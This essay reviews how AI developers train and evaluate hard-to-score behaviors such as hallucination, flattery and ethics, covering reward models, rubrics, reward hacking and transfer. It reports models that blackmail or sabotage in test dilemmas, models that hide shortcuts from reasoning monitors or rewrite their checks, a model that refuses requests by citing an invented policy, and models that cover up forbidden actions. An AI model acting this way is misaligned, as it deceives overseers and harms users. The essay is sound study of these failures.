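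Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a false statement. They conclude that adding more specialized hallucination tests won't help much while all the main tests reward guessing. They would instead change the scoring of the main tests and state the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, so that it is clear how confident a model should be before answering.

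The argument about scores is simple arithmetic and clearly right. Whether it explains how real models behave is less certain, because that assumes developers optimize their models for these benchmarks or train them with rewards that share the flaw. The paper offers some support for this assumption by reprinting a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The chart shows that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. But that is one old model, and the chart doesn't show which reward caused the change.

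If Kalai and colleagues are right, guessing is a third kind of problem, alongside neglect and Goodhart's law. The graders rewarded guessing from the start, so more evaluation of the same sort would have made the problem worse.

### A test that penalizes wrong answers

Two months after that paper, Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark with such a penalty, for similar reasons. It noted that in coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful, but a model should never make up a fact. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

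The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are false.

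The leading models differed widely on this in fall 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies had similar resources and faced the same public test, but they made very different choices about guessing.

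We can use the net scores to estimate how the models handled all the questions. The last column shows what would happen with a penalty of 3, which suits a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least 75% sure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 |
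| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 |

By accuracy alone, Opus is the best of the three and Argon the worst. By the published net score Carbon leads, but Opus still narrowly beats Argon despite giving about eight times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, Opus falls far behind both. The ranking therefore depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. A doctor and someone playing a trivia game could reasonably disagree about that, so even an easily scored behavior involves a disputed standard. (The last column takes the models' answers as they are. Opus might guess less if its instructions stated the higher penalty.)

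### Whether guessing fell

On an earlier version of the benchmark, guessing had fallen steeply. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from around the start of 2026, gives a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15%. OpenAI's rate fell less, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its rates aren't directly comparable with these.

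Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model. Some loss is expected, because a model that stops guessing also loses its lucky guesses. But GPT-6 Astra cut its guessing rate by 41 points while its accuracy rose by 4, so reducing guessing doesn't always lower accuracy.

These improvements came after the benchmark appeared and Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking. Adding it to the index is close to what Kalai and colleagues had recommended. Artificial Analysis credits reduced hallucination for part of Argon's rise in the index, so Google got a visible reward for the improvement. Across 86 models, scores on the benchmark's public and private questions were almost identical, so the models don't seem to have just memorized the public ones.

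But nobody outside the companies knows whether the index motivated the change. Customers had complained about invented facts for years, and Google and OpenAI may have been responding to them. Guessing was also easy to measure long before 2025, but hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction," according to the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field that Kalai and colleagues quote. If measurement were enough, those benchmarks should have reduced guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have had a rate of 92% in 2026.

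OpenAI's rate then moved the other way, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the current version of the benchmark. The successor still gained 5 points in the overall index and moved up to second place.

The index's design helps explain how that is possible. Suppose AA-Omniscience and the other eight tests count equally, and the net score enters the average unchanged. If a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly cut its guessing rate from 50% to 10%, its wrong answers would fall from 17.5% to 3.5% of the total, raising its net score by 14 points. That would add only about 1.6 points to the index, much less than GPT-6.2 Astra gained overall while guessing more.

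A developer can also improve a model's net score by teaching it more facts, without getting it to admit ignorance more often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For a company that cares mainly about its ranking, knowledge and coding skill can outweigh a high rate of guessing.

Scores for confident guessing were easy to produce and repeat, and anyone could look them up, yet one of the leading developers still let the guessing get worse. Anthropic reduced flattery within weeks of finding out where it was most common, even though the score for flattery was contested and depended on a model's judgment. Scores let the companies target their training and check the results, but how much each company did with them depended on what else it wanted from the model.

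## How developers train behaviors that no program can check

No program can check whether relationship advice is too flattering, but Anthropic trained Claude to flatter less by having another copy of Claude grade its answers. In much alignment work, developers similarly can't write a formula for the behavior they want, so they ask people to compare answers, have a model apply written principles, or have a model grade answers against a rubric. Developers created these methods because the behaviors were hard to score, so the methods are the strongest evidence against the idea that developers exclude such behaviors from training.

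### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviors that people can recognize but can't define or demonstrate. One was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot tried out movements, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from a reward model.
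2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model learned to predict the person's choices.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is given by the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's total minus B's. If A totals 2 and B totals 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Chatbot developers now use the same formula to compare whole answers. Training then penalizes the reward model by −ln of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the prediction at 95%.

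The robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing added about $25.

Training on human comparisons failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early play, so its scores for later play were unreliable. People therefore have to keep making comparisons throughout training as the agent's behavior changes.

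### What raters miss

A rater can spot a bad backflip in two seconds but may need an hour to find a mistake in a long answer. If raters miss the mistake, the reward model learns to reward whatever they responded to instead. According to research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), raters think assertive answers are more factual than they are, and models that imitate human ratings favor longer answers.

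In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human preferences didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

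Raters may also have no firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people who share the same values can still disagree about what "helpful" or "honest" means, and that unsure raters usually have to pick an answer anyway. It recommends adding an "unsure" option.

In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. People missed 91% of the swaps, and some then defended the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak. It doesn't mean that 91% of such ratings are wrong, since the original choices may have been sound and the page showed only one answer.

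Wu also reversed some ratings in a public dataset to see whether a developer would notice. Reversing 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% for a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, but its accuracy still looked acceptable. A developer who monitors only accuracy could lose much of the training signal without knowing it.

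### From written principles to training data

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model guided by written principles replaces many of the human raters. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains the current principles.

Developers can train on such a document by turning it into comparisons. In a version Anthropic has described for character traits, Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, answers each one in several ways and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. A preference model then learns from these rankings, much as the reward model for the backflip learned from a person's comparisons.

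The other way is to write good examples and train the model to imitate them, which requires no score during training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. One of their datasets consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. They made it in six steps:

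1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Have Claude answer it under temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

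Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior in the dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. Leaving out step 4 made little difference, but without step 6 the rate fell only to 19%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on Claude carefully applying the principles to each answer.

An ordinary grader did much worse. Kutasov and colleagues had first collected about 10,000 examples of Claude facing similar dilemmas and used a model judge to keep only those in which it behaved well. Training on these examples reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model from Claude's normal training was even less effective, which the researchers attribute to that model being poor at identifying what Claude should do in such situations. A reward model that rates everyday conversation well can still be of little use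 for behaviors that were rare in its training data.

The constitution can also cover broad qualities that would be awkward to score one at a time. Anthropic also generated stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations, and trained models on them. Generating such text is easy, but finding a version that works takes many attempts. The main risk is that the model learns to recite the principles without following them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that knew the constitution better also behaved better, which is some evidence against this. They don't expect the method to stop a model from gaming its rewards if the rest of its training encourages that.

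### Rubrics graded by a model

A rubric breaks a vague quality into criteria that a grader can check one by one. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that doctors wrote, combines the verdicts as follows:

r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here v is 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and w is its weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a user reports chest pain and the rubric has three criteria:

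| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a wrong dose of a drug | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **5/8 = 0.63** | **4/8 = 0.50** |

The short answer scores higher, as it should. But if the grader overlooks the wrong dose, the long answer gets 8/8 = 1. It also gets 1 from a perfect grader if the rubric has no criterion about doses, so a better grader solves only the first problem.

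Expert graders are too expensive to use for training. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work. Their time was worth about $48,500, or $16 a judgment. At that price, grading the 96,000 answers from one modest training run would cost about $1.5 million.

In one study, lawyers graded some answers against expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. Claude wrote the answers under instructions to aim for different levels of quality. Comparisons favored the answer meant to be better 67% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54% of the time, and a comparison took less than half as long as rubric grading. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, better and worse answers got the same points. However, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, so the lawyers may have been rewarding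 thoroughness or just picking the longer answer. The study gives a reason to doubt these rubrics, but it doesn't show that comparisons measure quality much better.

### How good the grader has to be

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether inexpensive models can do the grading. They screened 52 models and used 12 of them as graders to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained models on questions not used in training.

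Grading with Claude Opus cost about $133 per 1,000 tasks, and grading with Gemma 4 26B, a free-to-download Google model, cost 45 cents. At those rates, grading 96,000 answers costs about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Averaged over all the tests, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader for each test. Mostly choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy saved even more money, but the resulting models scored an average of 2.7 points below those trained with the best grader. On the full medical test, the gap was 6.2 points, and the models gained less than half of the available improvement.

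Agreement with the reference graders was a surprisingly poor guide to the results. These are the figures for the largest Qwen3 model on the full medical test:

| Grader used in training | Agreement with reference graders | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 37 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 11 |
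| No training | – | 33 |

Training with Qwen3 8B as the grader failed badly, even though Qwen3 8B agreed with the references about as often as Grok did. Nobody knows why. If graders made only random errors, similar accuracy should have led to similar results, so either the kind of error also matters or something else went wrong in that run.

The savings are impressive, but the comparison favors Gemma 4 26B, because Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing how well the models trained with it did. They also never trained a model with any of the three reference graders, so they can't rule out that a much more expensive grader would have produced a better model. And they didn't test for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. There was reason to suspect it, because the average answer in the legal and financial runs grew from around 2,000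 tokens to 4,900, almost the maximum allowed.

### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward hacking directly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models checked the graders' verdicts. The researchers counted how often all three rejected the credit on criteria for which the Qwen model had just begun to get it.

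On medical questions, the share of undeserved credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both graders mistakenly gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for claims the answer only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the required point.

The medical run with the strong grader produced the more worrying result. The leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

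About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and only 9% to checking facts or ruling things out. This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list what a good answer should mention but not every way it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics, so they haven't proved that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges without a rubric could also be mistaken, though model judges' usual bias toward longer answers can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

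Most of this is compatible with the good results from cheap graders, because a cheap grader can still be strong. Gemma 4 31B costs under a dollar per 1,000 tasks, yet in Plesner's medical tests it agreed with the references slightly more often than Mahmoud's strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did. Mahmoud's finding about incomplete rubrics also fits with Plesner's results, because Plesner and colleagues used rubrics both to train the models and to test them, so a fault that no rubric mentioned couldn't lower the score.

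The two papers' results on mediocre graders seem to conflict. Ministral 14B agreed with Plesner's references on only 73% of verdicts but still helped raise the medical score from 33 to 41. Mahmoud's weak grader agreed with its references on 83% of medical verdicts, yet the model increasingly exploited it. The length of training may explain some of the difference. Mahmoud's weakly graded model improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while Plesner's medical runs ended at around step 100. The steps weren't the same size, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a developer can use a mediocre grader safely by stopping early, provided that a measure other than the grader's own scores shows when to stop.

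A stronger model is not always a reliable check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then used them to train other models. Models trained with judges that gave a score immediately learned tricks that the larger judge marked down, while those trained with judges that reasoned first got high scores even from the larger judge. But one of the high-scoring models, a small Llama model, had done so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declaring its own refusal appropriate. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although anyone who read a few of its answers would have seen the problem. The judges also needed as many GPUs as the training itself.

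That result weakens both Plesner's and Mahmoud's conclusions somewhat, because both papers used models as their final graders. In checks against human judgment, two experts found no errors in 50 of Claude Opus's verdicts for Plesner, and Mahmoud's panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. But neither check would necessarily reveal a trick that a model learned later in training.

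Model judges can also miss faults that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised faulty answers either with or without feedback about the fault. Revisions made with feedback fixed the fault more often, but when a large model did the revising, model judges preferred the revisions made without feedback.

Researchers have begun to develop remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never optimizes a fixed list, but this can't help with faults that none of the criteria cover. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge known biases to test whether a method can detect when a model starts to exploit one.

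### Who makes the judgment

These methods still depend on evaluation, but people do much of it when they write the instructions rather than when they judge each answer. Someone who writes a rubric for emotional support might reward acknowledging the user's feelings but forget to penalize undeserved praise. A model trained on that rubric may become more flattering even if the grader applies it accurately. Someone who writes a constitution has similar power over far more behaviors, though the result also depends on how a model interprets the text.

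This arrangement makes hard-to-evaluate behaviors much easier to train, because one principle can apply to thousands of situations without anyone scoring each one. It helps less with finding out whether the training worked. All 10,000 examples in Anthropic's first attempt showed Claude behaving well, but Claude still misbehaved after training, which Anthropic knew because it could measure how often this happened. Without such a test, a developer might have assumed that the problem was solved. Anthropic also used the test to find that rewriting the answers was the step that mattered. A developer can therefore start training a behavior before it has a reliable evaluation, but will probably improve the behavior more slowly.

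### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer that does have a good test may be better off not training on it, because a model can learn to pass without acquiring the quality the test was meant to detect. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, compares training on a test to offering a reward for a translation. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If you put up a poster with the phrase and an offer of a million pounds for the translation, people will just look it up.

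The value of a test kept in reserve follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Suppose 20% of the models a developer might train are good, and good models are four times as likely as bad ones to pass a test. A pass then raises the odds that a model is good from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. One objection discussed in the essay is that both numbers may be much worse. If only 1% of models are good and they are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to just 2%, so a weak test can't make up for bad training.

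Critics reply that training on the test can still be the better choice. If the training raised the share of good models from 20% to 67% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 67% chance of a good model instead of 50%. The arithmetic is right, but the developer could not know that the share was 67%, because the test that might have shown it would no longer work.

Anthropic has tried both approaches. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations that resembled its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very unlike those in this training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues now consider such training risky because it can hide a broad problem without solving it, though they think it makes sense for narrow faults, such as falling for a particular trick that gets around safeguards.

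Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence that a model is good as a developer tries more versions, even if the developer never trains on the test. If a bad model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and a developer tries ten bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Developers deliberately hold some tests in reserve, which is an exception to the idea that they train whatever they can score. This also makes hard-to-evaluate behaviors more expensive to train and test, since a careful developer needs one way to judge the behavior during training and another for the finished model, different enough to catch the first one's mistakes. The second might be just another set of software tests for code, but for medical advice it could mean paying a second group of doctors.

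## What happens to behaviors that training does not target

A developer that keeps a test out of training, or neglects a behavior altogether, has to hope that training on other things will improve the behavior. How much neglect matters depends largely on transfer, the effect of training on behaviors it did not target. An untargeted behavior may improve, as science scores did in Florida schools under pressure over reading and math. It may also stay as the model learned it from its original training text, or get worse because of what the developer rewarded elsewhere.

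### How an unscored behavior changes

Training can change a behavior that isn't scored if the behavior affects what is scored. Suppose a coding model tries a task eight times and the grader only runs the software tests. In four attempts, the model stops to ask before changing a shared file. This takes time, and only one of the four passes, compared with three of the other four. GRPO, a training method that compares attempts within a group, here gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts that asked therefore average −0.5 and the others +0.5, so training makes the model ask less often.

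The same arithmetic can help. If the model had reread its code in four attempts and passed three of them, compared with one of the other four, training would make rereading more common. In a simplified setting, where training can adjust only how often the model shows the behavior, the push on it is proportional to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where p is the share of attempts that show the behavior, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without it. If the two averages are equal, there is no push. Rare behaviors also get little: at p = 1% the push is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%.

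Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training. The framework is meant to show which of them make misaligned traits more common, a question so far debated mostly through qualitative arguments.

These pressures act on behaviors that occur during training. In a situation unlike any in training, the model has to generalize, and it may rely on the wrong feature. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always on the right in training. The agent learned to move right. When the coin was on the left, the agent missed it, though it could still move around as well as before. Similarly,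 a chatbot that learns to refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversation may have learned to avoid harm, or it may have learned only to refuse a certain type of message.

### Good conduct that spread

Some of the best evidence for helpful transfer comes from Anthropic's work on Claude's misbehavior in fictional dilemmas. The main test averages results from three dilemmas, in which Claude has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues compared two ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. One used dilemmas much like those in the test. The other used conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical problems but never has to act and has no tools.

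| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, screened for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

For the third row, the researchers had Claude write its answers under temporary instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect rules while objecting openly to unjust ones. These answers explained why the bad option was wrong more often than the answers used for the second row, which tended to pass over it.

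Training on the advice conversations matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced better results on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on such audits. A developer who had only the test would have rated the two final models as equally good.

Training on documents also worked, although the documents contain no examples of Claude answering anyone. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on generated texts about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate in the dilemma about blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit persisted through a later round of reinforcement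 learning.

Good conduct spread a long way here, from giving advice in a chat to deciding whether to blackmail an engineer, but both are plainly about ethics. The result doesn't suggest that a model will become better at, say, judging when a worried patient should go to hospital. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their datasets on these dilemmas, so the best version may have scored well partly because it suited these particular dilemmas. The audit makes this less of a worry because it covered much more than the dilemmas.

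OpenAI found something similar when it used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The training improved results on several alignment benchmarks, according to the summary in *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). OpenAI did not release the details of its data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used 100 training steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts in all.

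The trained model showed more of the good traits in subject areas that the training had left out. It also did better on alignment benchmarks and held up better when a prompt told it to play a harmful character. When Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment on two other models, the results were much weaker, so how well the training transfers can vary greatly between models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

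Optimizing for a test can also bring improvements outside it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to fix ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise its scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

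This seems to conflict with Kutasov's finding about training on cases like the test, but the set-ups differ. Chen's agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once without much damage to general ability, which is harder to do by fitting the peculiarities of one test. The good results also come from the best methods the agents found, which would not have included Kutasov's first, unsuccessful attempt. Finally, an agent trying to fix deception mainly had to reduce deception in new settings, while Kutasov's audit looked for many kinds of misbehavior.

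Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they have public benchmarks. If developers hand such work to agents, failures with a benchmark could become very easy to fix, while fixing the rest would still depend on human researchers or on lucky transfer from training on other behaviors.

### Why training often stays narrow

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is much less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov's results. By then, Anthropic had used the new methods on at least two generations of its main models. Claude models had meanwhile attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they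 were not allowed to take.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best after a long search. Lindsey assesses alignment training in general, and the word "often" in that assessment allows for exceptions. Kutasov's first attempt, which used the screened dilemmas, would support Lindsey's assessment.

The original problem was a failure of transfer. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behavior used ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not once Claude could read a company's email and send messages on its own.

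Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training in good conduct might have rewarded it by accident, the training in skills such as coding might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. They think that when a situation is too different from those in the safety training, the model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs.

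Two experiments support this. In one sabotage scenario, the AI misbehaved considerably more when it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name. The stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though that training included nothing new about how Claude should act in such a scenario, apparently by changing the model's predictions of how AIs in general behave. So a behavior that training leaves unchanged is not neutral, because internet text and books have already shaped it.

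Small differences between training and use can limit transfer. Kutasov and colleagues took their chat exercises, left the users' messages unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never needed. Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster on the dilemmas. The effect was small, but the change took almost no effort, and the result means that part of the gap came from something as superficial as whether the prompt included a list of tools.

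What a model says about its values may change without its behavior changing. ICLR describes two relevant studies. In the 2024 study, models that gave safe answers to open questions often failed to pick the safe option when the same question was multiple choice. In the 2025 study, models endorsed a value in the abstract and then acted against it in a concrete scenario. Models that Anthropic trained on documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored perfectly on the dilemmas.

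This makes it risky for developers to assume that a behavior is fine because related behaviors are. Kutasov and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies train their models' skills on new kinds of tasks, because safety training that once covered most uses will cover a smaller share of them.

### Training on a visible sign

Untargeted behavior can also get worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention, which someone checking the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

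Suppose honest work on a hard task earns an average reward of 0.4 and a shortcut earns 0.9. Suppose the developer then subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Attempt | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes an open shortcut less rewarding than honest work. But an unmentioned shortcut still earns more than twice the reward of honest work, and training will increasingly favor it once it is common enough to be reinforced. Some of the drop in open shortcuts may be a real move to honest work rather than to unmentioned shortcuts, so the drop alone can't show whether the problem has improved.

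The mention of a shortcut is a visible sign of the behavior and is much easier to score than the behavior itself. Training against the sign weakens the link between the two, which is Goodhart's law. The run also made the model less open about what it was doing, which nobody had intended. The same could happen with flattery. A grader that penalizes phrases like "brilliant idea" would probably remove the phrases, but the model might still agree with bad ideas in more measured language, which would be harder to detect.

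Google's case was an accident in a single training run, but it is consistent with earlier research. According to ICLR, Baker and colleagues (2025) saw models learn many ways of cheating on coding tasks, such as rewriting the function that checked their work. When the researchers penalized misbehavior a monitor had spotted, models could still misbehave in ways the monitor missed.

Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, which it treats as more useful as evidence than as a training target. This policy is an exception to the idea that developers train whatever they can score, because a program or another model can easily search the reasoning for talk of shortcuts.

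That evidence may be losing value anyway. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readable reasoning was a useful by-product of how earlier models worked, and it could disappear as models improve even if no developer penalizes it.

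Bad behavior can spread as widely as good behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Later studies traced this to patterns inside the model that correspond to a kind of villainous character. Researchers could cause the effect by strengthening those patterns and suppress it by weakening them. Other researchers found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to reward hack.

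These results are nearly the reverse of Kutasov's. In both, training on a narrow set of texts seems to have changed how the model represents its own character, and the change showed up in situations the texts never mentioned. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful material, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training does this by accident. But a coding task whose tests the model can cheat also repeatedly rewards bad conduct, and a developer who treats the cheating as only a coding problem could overlook effects on how the model behaves toward users.

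### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most reinforcement learning for skills aims at correct answers and has no moral content, but there is so much of it that its side effects matter a great deal. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked which areas besides math and coding have hard problems whose answers a computer could grade, and how far improvement in those areas would spill over into everything else. She thought developers concentrated on math and coding mainly because they could grade answers there at scale.

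Toner distinguished having a definite answer from being easy to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A request for a poem that meets certain constraints has no single right answer, but a grader can quickly check whether a poem meets them. Spillover therefore matters for some factual questions as well as questions of taste.

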